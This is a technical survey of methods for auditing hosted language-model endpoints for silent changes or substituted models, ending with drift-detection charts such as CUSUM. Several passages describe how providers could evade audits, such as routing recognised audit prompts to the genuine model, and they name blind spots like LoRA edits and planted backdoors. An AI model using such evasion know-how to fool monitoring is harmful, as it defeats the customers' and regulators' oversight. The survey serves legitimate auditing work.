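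Suppose a customer tracks one token and gets logprobs of −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02 in July, then −1.10, −1.11 and −1.12 in September. The averages differ by 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide six numbers into two labelled groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference that large. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold even though the two sets don't overlap. With ten responses from each period there are 184,756 possible splits, so two sets that don't overlap would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

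A single-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its output on almost any prompt. Longer prompts helped very little, with the AUC differing by only about 0.01 between the shortest prompt and the longest (33 tokens).

### How small a change it can detect

The 290 altered models, which the researchers call TinyChange, are 58 variants of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned some variants for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. For others, they removed from about a thousandth of the weights to all of them, or added random noise. They mixed the test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server, and compared logprob tracking with two alternatives.

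| Method | What it measures | ROC AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap substantially (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that logprob tracking is more accurate on average than the benchmark. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. Logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when the researchers removed 1/1,024 of the weights, the benchmark when they removed 1/16, and Model Equality Testing when they removed half.

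The cost advantage is very large, but the figures assume GPT-4.1 prices and only one response per prompt each hour. A test in these experiments used ten responses from each model, so a customer paying that price would need ten hours after a change to collect enough responses.

All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional numbers instead of the whole model. One LoRA step moved the weights of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This matters for detecting tampering because an attacker may well choose LoRA, which takes less computation. TinyChange also contains no models with planted backdoors. Planting one would probably take more than one training step and so shift the logprobs enough to notice, but the experiment did not test this.

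### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They did not use the permutation test to decide what counted as a change, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced more than 3,700 false alarms over the 42.8 endpoint-years they observed. The test also assumes that responses from the two periods are interchangeable if the model is the same, which may not be true if traffic follows a daily cycle.

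Instead, they compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. They flagged a change if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. Fireworks had 9 suspected changes on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19.

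These figures could easily be too low. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, and the method could detect far smaller shifts in the laboratory. A gradual change might also never trigger an alarm, because each day is compared only with the day before. CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations over time, might catch it.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers contacted some providers about changes the researchers had suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

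Many customers cannot use this method. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

### Border inputs

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which Chauvin and colleagues published in 2026, uses only the tokens that an endpoint returns. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most probable first token. Like the markers in TamperNN, border inputs are sensitive because a small change in the model can shift the output toward one of the options.

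Suppose "The" and "A" have equal logits for some prompt, and fine-tuning then raises the logit of "The" by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "The" rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a customer would need about 108,000 samples to detect the change with error rates of 5%. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises from 50% to 88%, and 17 samples are enough.

Suppose that the logit of "The" had started one unit higher than that of "A". At a temperature of 0.01, the model would practically always return "The" both before and after the change, so no realistic number of samples would reveal it.

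The general result uses a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The signal is how much a change in the weights affects the token probabilities, and the noise comes from random sampling. For a small change,

SNR² = (1/*T*²) *h*ᵀ*J*ᵀ Σ *J* *h*

Here *h* is the direction in which the weights move, *J* describes how quickly each logit responds, and Σ describes the randomness of the sampled token. For a given size of change, number of samples and false-alarm rate, the missed-detection rate of the best possible test depends only on this ratio. With two tokens, the formula reduces to

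SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) *d*² / *T*²

where *p* is the probability of one token and *d* is the difference between the rates at which the two logits respond. If *d* is 1, the values are:

| Temperature | Tied tokens | Logits one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | effectively 0 |

Lowering the temperature amplifies the effect of a change but also makes the output more predictable. If one token has a clear lead, the second effect is stronger, and the ratio falls to zero as the temperature does. If the tokens are tied, *p* stays at one half and the ratio grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tied tokens, except when a change raises or lowers all the tied logits by exactly the same amount, which is extremely unlikely for a random change.

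Exact ties between logits are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur because logits can take any value. The researchers attribute the ties to rounding and to the fluctuations described above.

### Finding and using border inputs

To find border inputs, the customer sends many one-token prompts to the endpoint at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, three attempts reveal the tie 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two attempts. A fourth attempt would mostly waste money on prompts with no tie. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests with two or three attempts per prompt and about 460 with four.

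The customer then samples each border input 50 times to form the baseline. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only one of the two periods raises an alarm. But if two tokens are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that three new samples from an unchanged model will all give the same token, which would raise a false alarm. The practical version uses five border inputs. For each one, it computes the *total variation distance* between the old and new token frequencies (half the sum of the absolute differences), then averages the five distances.

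If the baseline is evenly split between two tokens, three new samples divided two to one give a distance of about 0.17, and three identical ones give 0.5. A model that now always picks one of the tied tokens therefore scores 0.5 on every prompt. An alarm set at an average of 0.5 would detect every such collapse, and an unchanged model would trigger it only about once in a thousand tests (0.25⁵), assuming that the five results are independent.

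On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best token-only alternative reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. For models with a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT had an AUC of 0.87.

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after trying 2,000 prompts and including models that must reason before they answer. On two endpoints, the provider hid the reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token.

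They had already monitored a different selection of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To rule out brief fluctuations, they counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two other changes, on DeepSeek endpoints at other providers, might reflect a similar replacement, but the only evidence is that Together had made one a few days earlier.

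### What an alarm leaves unknown

After an alarm, the customer knows that the outputs have shifted but not why. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare case in which the provider explained the change. In December 2025 the paper's system, Stability Monitor, raised an alarm on an endpoint run by Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider. An outsider could not have worked out from the alarm alone that nobody had tampered with the model.

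Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests for each check and converts the responses into vectors to measure how far apart they are. For each prompt, it calculates the *energy distance*, which is twice the average distance between responses from different periods, minus the average distances within each period. A permutation test gives a p-value, and the system accumulates evidence over successive checks. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

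Some endpoints vary so much that it is hard to say what counts as a change. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. A provider that sends requests to several kinds of hardware can trigger frequent alarms without updating anything, but it is impossible to tell from the alarms alone whether that happened at DeepInfra.

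An alarm is also weak evidence of harm. A large shift in the first token after "x" may make no practical difference to a customer who summarises contracts, while a much smaller shift could break software that expects answers in an exact format. To find out whether a change matters, the customer has to test the model on the task itself, preferably with known correct answers, as Chen and colleagues did. Logprob tracking and B3IT are most useful for deciding when to pay for that larger test.

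A customer can't tell the intent behind a change from the outputs either, and the provider may not answer if asked. If the provider publishes a changelog, as Together does, comparing its dates with the date of the change can help, but a matching entry doesn't prove that nothing else changed that day.

### What silence leaves unknown

If no alarm occurs, the customer still knows nothing about changes made before the first observation, such as earlier quantization or a backdoor already in place. The same problem can return after every alarm. Stability Monitor uses the latest measurements as its new baseline after declaring a change, and B3IT may need a new search because the old prompts may no longer produce ties. Resetting the baseline is sensible when a provider updates its models often, but if the change was an attack, later measurements will be compared with the attacker's version. The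 customer should also keep the old baseline, since it can show whether the endpoint later returns to its earlier behaviour.

A test that detects no change is also weak evidence against changes that are brief or affect few requests. A daily check could easily miss an edit as short-lived as the one to Grok's prompt in May 2025, and a small sample could miss a fault as rare as Anthropic's routing error was at first. If a provider shortens long answers at busy times by making the token that ends an answer more likely, a test of the first token cannot detect the change unless it also affects how answers begin.

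Monitoring that starts late is still better than none. Chauvin and colleagues note that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the provider will keep serving it. If the regulator starts monitoring on the day of the assessment, months without an alert are reasonable evidence that the results still apply, within the limits of what the monitor can detect.

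## Can an outsider tell whether a hosted model is the one named?

Logprob tracking and B3IT compare an endpoint's current outputs with its past ones, so they cannot show whether it ever served the advertised model. To check that, an auditor needs a reference from a source other than the provider.

For an open-weight model, the auditor can make a reference by downloading the weights and running them. The auditor can then generate as many answers as they want from the local copy. They can also use it to calculate the probability that the genuine model would produce any text the endpoint returns, even if the provider doesn't offer logprobs.

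The auditor has to check this reference too, because an auditor who downloads a stranger's quantized copy by mistake might accuse an honest provider. The publisher's signed manifest, if there is one, can confirm that the files are the official release. Numerical precision, the prompt template and the temperature can also change the answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and asked for the most probable token at every step. The answers never exactly matched those from their local copies. Auditors therefore compare many answers statistically.

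### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. In the main experiments, the auditor gives the endpoint and the local copy the same 25 short passages from Wikipedia and samples about ten continuations per passage from each source. Each continuation is up to 50 tokens long, sampled at a temperature of 1. The test measures whether continuations from different sources resemble each other less than continuations from the same source.

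The measure of resemblance is a *Hamming kernel*, *k*, which counts the positions where two continuations have the same token. If *a* and *a*′ are two continuations from the local copy, and *b* and *b*′ are two from the endpoint, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is

MMD = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

where E means the average over all such pairs for the same prompt.

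Suppose the local copy returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint returns "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two outputs from each source agree in two positions. The four pairs from different sources agree in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the two sources were the same model, average agreement would be about the same within each source and between them, and the MMD would be close to zero.

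To get a p-value, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets of answers from the local copy and records how often their MMD is at least as large as the observed MMD. The auditor can also shuffle the existing answers between the two sources instead, as in logprob tracking.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and *watermarking* (a statistical pattern a provider adds to text to recognise it later). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference few customers would care about.

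In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as failing only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of the released weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

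This was an early sign that customers can't assume a hosted model is the one named, but it does not establish that 11 endpoints served the wrong model. Perplexity's answers were unusually similar to one another, which a low temperature could also cause. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

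### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider might notice the same prompt arriving ten times and send those requests to the genuine model. The test that Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* avoids this by asking the endpoint for only one answer per prompt and doing the repetition locally:

1. Send 100 different prompts, taken from real conversations, to the endpoint once each.
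2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy.
3. Score every answer by its *log-rank*. The genuine model ranks each token by probability, with 1 for the most probable, and the score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. Find where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local scores. If 30 of them are lower, its percentile is 0.3.

If the endpoint serves the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The *Cramér–von Mises test* measures how far they depart from that. With *n* percentiles sorted in increasing order,

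ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th smallest percentile. For four prompts, the evenly spaced values are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of about 0.02, which is unremarkable. Percentiles of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61, which is above the usual 5% cutoff of roughly 0.46.

In the experiments, the rank test and Model Equality Testing each sent 100 requests to the endpoint, so the API bill was similar. The rank test extracts more information from each request but needs 10,000 local answers. The share of requests that went to a substitute model ranged from 0% to 100%. Averaged over these shares, the rank test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Model Equality Testing. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. Both were good at detecting a hidden system prompt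 that removed the model's safety restrictions.

The rank test also tolerates superficial differences in formatting. Hugging Face's service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. With the space missing, Model Equality Testing, which compares characters when the provider does not return tokens, flagged the endpoint every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. Restoring the space lowered Model Equality Testing's rate to 21%.

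Part of that remainder may come from differences in hardware. When the researchers moved a local model to a different type of GPU, the rank test raised an alarm 6% to 9% of the time and Model Equality Testing did so 8% to 14% of the time, although both had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

### How an honest endpoint can fail

Both tests depend on the auditor knowing the provider's settings. Suppose an auditor asks for a colour, and the genuine model answers "blue" 75% of the time and "red" 25% of the time at a temperature of 1. The provider runs the same weights but sets the temperature to 0.5. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and the endpoint answers "blue" 90% of the time.

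The auditor collects 100 answers from each source. The local copy answers "blue" 75 times and the endpoint 90 times. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the auditor rejects an honest endpoint. Collecting more answers would make this mistake more likely, because the two distributions are different.

If the auditor accepts any temperature between 0.5 and 1, they must accept any share of "blue" answers between 75% and 90%. A different model that answers "blue" 85% of the time would then pass too. The more settings the auditor accepts, the harder it becomes to detect a substitute.

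However, some answers would be suspicious at any of these temperatures. If the genuine model almost never says "teal", a few teals among the 100 answers would be hard to explain by temperature. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on such answers.

### API-TAIL and the family of honest settings

Providers choose their own temperatures and system prompts, usually without documenting them. They may also discard unlikely tokens before sampling (truncation) and penalize repeated words. API-TAIL therefore tests a *composite null hypothesis*, that the answers are consistent with the named model under at least one of a set of settings an honest provider might use.

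The auditor sends, for example, 200 ordinary prompts once each and runs the genuine model over the answers. A token's *surprisal* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. For an answer of *L* tokens, the score at temperature *T* is

*z*(*T*) = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where the sums run over the *L* tokens, *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. If the expected total is 40 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a total surprisal of 61 scores 3.5.

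The auditor then finds the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to about zero. Most honest settings shift the predictability of all the answers in the same direction, and this step removes much of that shift. If a substitute wrote 20 of the 200 answers, some of those 20 will still look strange, so the auditor counts the scores above 3.

To set the threshold, the researchers ran the genuine model locally under 16 to 19 honest configurations and simulated audits of each. For each configuration, they found the number of strange answers that 95% of the audits did not exceed, and they used the highest of these numbers as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7, so eight strange answers out of 200 would raise an alarm.

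The evaluation covered 26 honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. Another seven endpoints supplied answers from six substitute models. The API charges for all 143,955 responses came to about $30. The table shows the results for 200 requests when one closely related model answered 10% of them.

| Claimed model | Maximum answer length | Highest false-alarm rate on an honest endpoint | Detection rate |
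|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. Substitutes from other model families were the easiest to detect. The hardest was the previous Qwen release, Qwen3.6-27B, as served on its developer's own platform. With long answers, API-TAIL detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers.

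When the API-TAIL team recalibrated Model Equality Testing and the rank test to accept the same honest settings, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions in short answers. The team had adapted both rival tests itself. It also simulated the endpoints with substitutions by mixing substitute answers with locally generated ones, so the detection rates haven't been confirmed on a provider known to be cheating.

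An audit's result can depend on which settings count as honest. The Qwen developer's own endpoint seems to apply a penalty for repeating words. When the family of honest settings left out such penalties, short-answer audits flagged that endpoint 27% of the time. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. The family did include copies with 4-bit weights, so audits almost never flagged the three Qwen endpoints that served 4-bit versions. A customer who had paid for full precision would want a narrower family, and would have to accept more false alarms.

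### Single-token fingerprints

The three tests described so far work best with a local copy of the model, which is expensive for a large model and impossible for a closed one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) instead compares an endpoint with a trusted one, using questions that need only a one-word answer. Language models asked for a random number between 1 and 100 give some numbers far more often than others. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

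Bruckner asked 165 models for numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and similar items. Ten tasks in four languages made 40 questions, and most models answered each one 30 times at a temperature of 1. A model's fingerprint is the set of its answer frequencies. To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner calculates the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* for each question and averages the results. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common.

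The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common. It was 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight questions, which take about 120 requests. The whole survey cost $34.44.

If most providers are honest, these errors can lead to more false accusations than correct ones. Suppose an auditor tests 100 endpoints, of which five serve the wrong model. At a 7.3% error rate, the auditor would expect to catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about seven honest providers. The test is accurate enough to help decide which endpoints to examine more closely, but not to justify accusing a provider.

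The error rates are also optimistic for most audits, because Bruckner estimated them by splitting one set of answers from each model into two halves. When the reference came from a different provider, the ROC AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers serving the same model differed by more than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. Bruckner's claim that these pairs differed more than two distinct models typically do is too strong, because 95% of different-model comparisons were further apart than that cutoff.

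One finding did not depend on a trusted copy of the model being tested, Palmyra X5. Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model. The model's fingerprint was about as close to an open-weight Qwen model's as two samples from the same model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical anomaly and makes no claim about intent.

The method excludes models that always reason before answering, including OpenAI's o-series, because the reasoning changes how the model picks its answer. A provider could also recognise the published questions and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit, but has not yet tested whether the fingerprint still works afterwards.

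### Testing descent from a named model

An endpoint can fail an equality test because it serves either an altered version of the named model or an unrelated one. *Model provenance testing* can help distinguish these cases by checking whether one model derives from another, for example by fine-tuning. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) takes its baseline from unrelated models of a similar kind, called controls.

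The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and the controls, and records only the next token from each. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect's token matches the parent's 620 times, and those of three controls 480, 450 and 410 times. A *z-test* for each control checks whether chance could explain the parent's lead. The *Holm–Bonferroni* correction sets stricter thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons. With three controls, the p-values, from smallest to largest, must be no more than about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. If all three pass, as they easily would here, the tester concludes that the suspect derives from the parent.

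On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the derivations the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real derivations. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

Poorly chosen controls are a common source of error. If the tester compares two independently trained coding models using only general-purpose models as controls, the coding models may seem related merely because both write code. A control that derives from the supposed parent will agree with the suspect too often and hide a real connection. Heavy retraining can also erase the evidence. Bruckner found that one NVIDIA model, documented as a derivative of Llama 3.3, had a fingerprint closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

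A positive result doesn't show that the suspect model is intact. A fine-tuned copy with a backdoor could pass because it is still a descendant of the original.

### What the methods need and where they fail

| Method | Reference needed | Typical requests to the endpoint | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Local copy or trusted endpoint | 250, for under $1 | Unknown settings, formatting differences |
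| Rank-based uniformity test | Local copy | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Unknown settings, 8-bit quantization |
| API-TAIL | Local copy | 200, for under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a GPU | Closely related releases, added system prompts |
| Single-token fingerprints | Trusted endpoint | 120 to 240, usually for less than a few cents | Models that always reason, differences between providers |
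| Provenance testing | Supposed parent and unrelated models | One token per prompt | Badly chosen controls, heavy retraining |

Cai and colleagues compared several older approaches and found each easy to evade. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Models often named their family correctly but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt stating that the model was Llama usually produced that answer. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style had distinguished different models about 98% of the time in earlier research, but they did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals.

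Benchmarks were little better at detecting quantization. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also blame a poor score on that setting.

Cai and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from that copy. Gao and colleagues, who developed the test, had reported good results at 8 bits, so its performance probably depends on details of the prompts and the quantization.

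Comparing the endpoint's logprobs with those of a local copy of the named model was the strongest software-only method. It works only if the provider returns logprobs, and 4 of the 11 providers in the March 2025 survey, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, did not. A dishonest provider could also compute correct logprobs for requests that look like an audit and use the substitute model for all others. Cai and colleagues consider attested inference more robust, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

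### Closed models

If the weights are secret, the best available reference is usually the developer's own endpoint. This is enough to check a relay, a reseller that claims to pass requests on to a model such as GPT-5. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send the relay a total of 250 requests using five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number from a list. They compare the answer frequencies with a stored set from the official endpoint. In tests on 16 models, including closed ones, the method usually detected a complete substitution. They estimated audit costs for four models, which ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit.

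The same frequencies can help estimate what share of requests a relay diverts. If the official model picks 7 in 60% of its answers, a suspected substitute picks it in 10%, and the relay picks it in 50%, the relay is probably sending about a fifth of its requests to the substitute. The full method combines all the questions and considers several possible substitutes. It assumes the relay diverts the same share of every kind of request, which would be false if the relay recognised the questions. A relay can also fail the test while serving the right model if it changes the system prompt or the sampling settings.

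Some relays, which are unofficial services that sell access to closed models, seem to mislead their customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that one relay's answers, sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, differed from the official models' answers on mathematics and science tests. A separate fingerprinting tool also indicated a mismatch. The researchers caution that passing such a test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

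None of this helps a customer who doubts the developer's own endpoint. If the developer quietly serves a quantized version under the original name, every relay will be compared against that version. An auditor can look for changes since launch if they have answers recorded then, but otherwise they have no independent standard.

Some closed models are also available from large cloud companies, so an auditor can compare providers. If their answers agree, the providers are probably serving the same model, but the developer may have given them all the same altered files. If the answers differ, the auditor can't tell which provider has departed from the original. Bruckner found a sizeable difference between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI. An update, approved quantization or different serving software could explain it, and an auditor can't tell from the fingerprints alone which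 endpoint, if either, still serves the model that OpenAI first released.

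## How is drift measured when no period is known to be normal?

An operator without a verified reference may still have months of records from the live system, such as the share of requests it refused or the average length of its answers. Even if nobody can say that any of those months was normal, the operator can use the records to check whether the system behaved the same way throughout. Statisticians developed methods for doing this in factories, and engineers now apply them to machine learning. For example, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses them at American Express for models whose correct answers are not immediately available.

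### What can change, and what shows without labels

Suppose a retailer uses a model to pick out refund requests from customers' emails. The inputs may change, for example if the retailer expands into Spain and more emails arrive in Spanish. The relation between inputs and correct answers may also change. If the retailer starts to count exchanges as refunds, an email asking for an exchange needs a different answer than before. The outputs may change too, for example if the model marks 15% of emails as refund requests instead of 10%.

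Drift can be a change in the inputs, P(*X*), in the correct answer for a given input, P(*y*|*X*), or in the model's answers, P(*ŷ*). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names *virtual drift* for the first and *real drift* for the second. An operator can measure changes in inputs and outputs without labels (the correct answers, which people usually have to supply). Detecting real drift typically requires labels, because the inputs and the model's answers may look the same as before even though the correct answers have changed.

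Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 drift detectors by shuffling seven real datasets and introducing changes at known points. One detector, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. When they rearranged the input columns, its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 means that it found every drift and raised no false alarms. When they instead changed the correct answer for one class of examples, it scored zero.

Labels may also arrive too late to help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A monitor of the inputs never raised an alarm. A monitor of precision raised one when labels were available immediately, but when labels took a month to arrive, it raised none within the 33 simulated days.

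Changes in a model's outputs are easy to measure, but they can come from the inputs as well as the model. Suppose the refund model marks 10% of English emails and 30% of Spanish ones. If the Spanish share of emails grows from zero to a quarter, the share the model marks will rise from 10% to 15%, even though the model hasn't changed. Logprob tracking and B3IT avoid this problem by sending the same prompts every time, but a monitor of live traffic can't do that. Detectors based on the model's error rate have a similar problem. In *What Changed?* (2026), every calibrated detector of this kind raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which would have led an operator to retrain the model unnecessarily.

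### The two phases of process control

Statistical process control begins with Phase I, in which an analyst takes readings from a period when the process was running normally and estimates their average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. In Phase II, the analyst compares new readings with those estimates. The simplest chart raises an alarm if a reading is more than 3*σ* from *μ*. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 readings.

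That chart is slow to detect small shifts. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. For upward shifts, it starts at zero and calculates

*C*ₙ = max(0, *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

where *z*ₙ = (*x*ₙ − *μ*)/*σ* is the new reading in standard units, and *k* is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. The alarm goes off when *C*ₙ exceeds a limit *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, a steady rise of 1*σ* adds 0.5 per reading on average, so the chart detects it after about ten readings. The 3*σ* rule takes 44 on average. If nothing changes, this CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 930 readings.

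These figures assume that the analyst knows *μ* and *σ* exactly. An average estimated from 25 readings is typically off by 0.2*σ*. If it is 0.2*σ* too low, the chart gives a false alarm about every 200 readings instead of every 930. If it is 0.2*σ* too high, false alarms are more than 5,000 readings apart, but the chart is slower to detect a real rise. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) criticises analysts for treating Phase I estimates as free of error.

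A longer Phase I reduces this random error, but it doesn't help if the process was already faulty. The estimates then describe the fault, and Phase II tests whether the fault is still there.

### Charts that calibrate as they go

A self-starting chart omits Phase I and compares each reading with all the earlier ones. Douglas Hawkins published a CUSUM of this kind in 1987. For normally distributed readings, it works as follows:

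1. Calculate the average *x̄* and standard deviation *s* of the first *n* − 1 readings.
2. Calculate *T*ₙ = √((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*x*ₙ − *x̄*)/*s* for the new reading.
3. Find the percentile of *T*ₙ in Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, which *T*ₙ follows if nothing has changed.
4. Convert that percentile to the equivalent score in a standard normal distribution, and add the score to an ordinary CUSUM.

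The conversion accounts for how little the analyst knows at the start. Suppose the first three readings are 10, 11 and 12, and the fourth is 14. The fourth is three standard deviations above the average of the first three, but its score is only about 1.5, because three readings are weak evidence of what is normal. After 100 readings with the same average and spread, a 14 would score about 2.9. The false-alarm rate is therefore correct from the third reading onward, even though *μ* and *σ* are unknown.

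However, the running average gradually absorbs any change. Suppose the level rises by 1*σ* after ten readings. The next reading is 1*σ* above the running average, but after ten readings at the new level the gap is 0.5*σ*, and after 90 it is 0.1*σ*. If the chart doesn't detect an early change soon after it happens, it probably never will.

*A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts* (Bourazas, 2024) compares a later version by Hawkins and Olwell with a Bayesian chart, which starts from the analyst's prior beliefs about the process. Both assume a particular type of distribution. According to *CUSUM ARL* (2019), a fully satisfactory self-starting chart of this type exists only for the normal distribution. Charts based on ranks don't need this assumption because they record only where each reading falls among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the tenth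 reading has a one in ten chance of being the highest so far, whatever the distribution.

### CUSUM with an unknown starting level

Another approach is to consider every date on which the level could have changed. Each possible date divides the readings into *n*₁ earlier ones with average *x̄*₁ and *n*₂ later ones with average *x̄*₂. The analyst calculates

*G* = (*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)) × (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂)²/*σ*²

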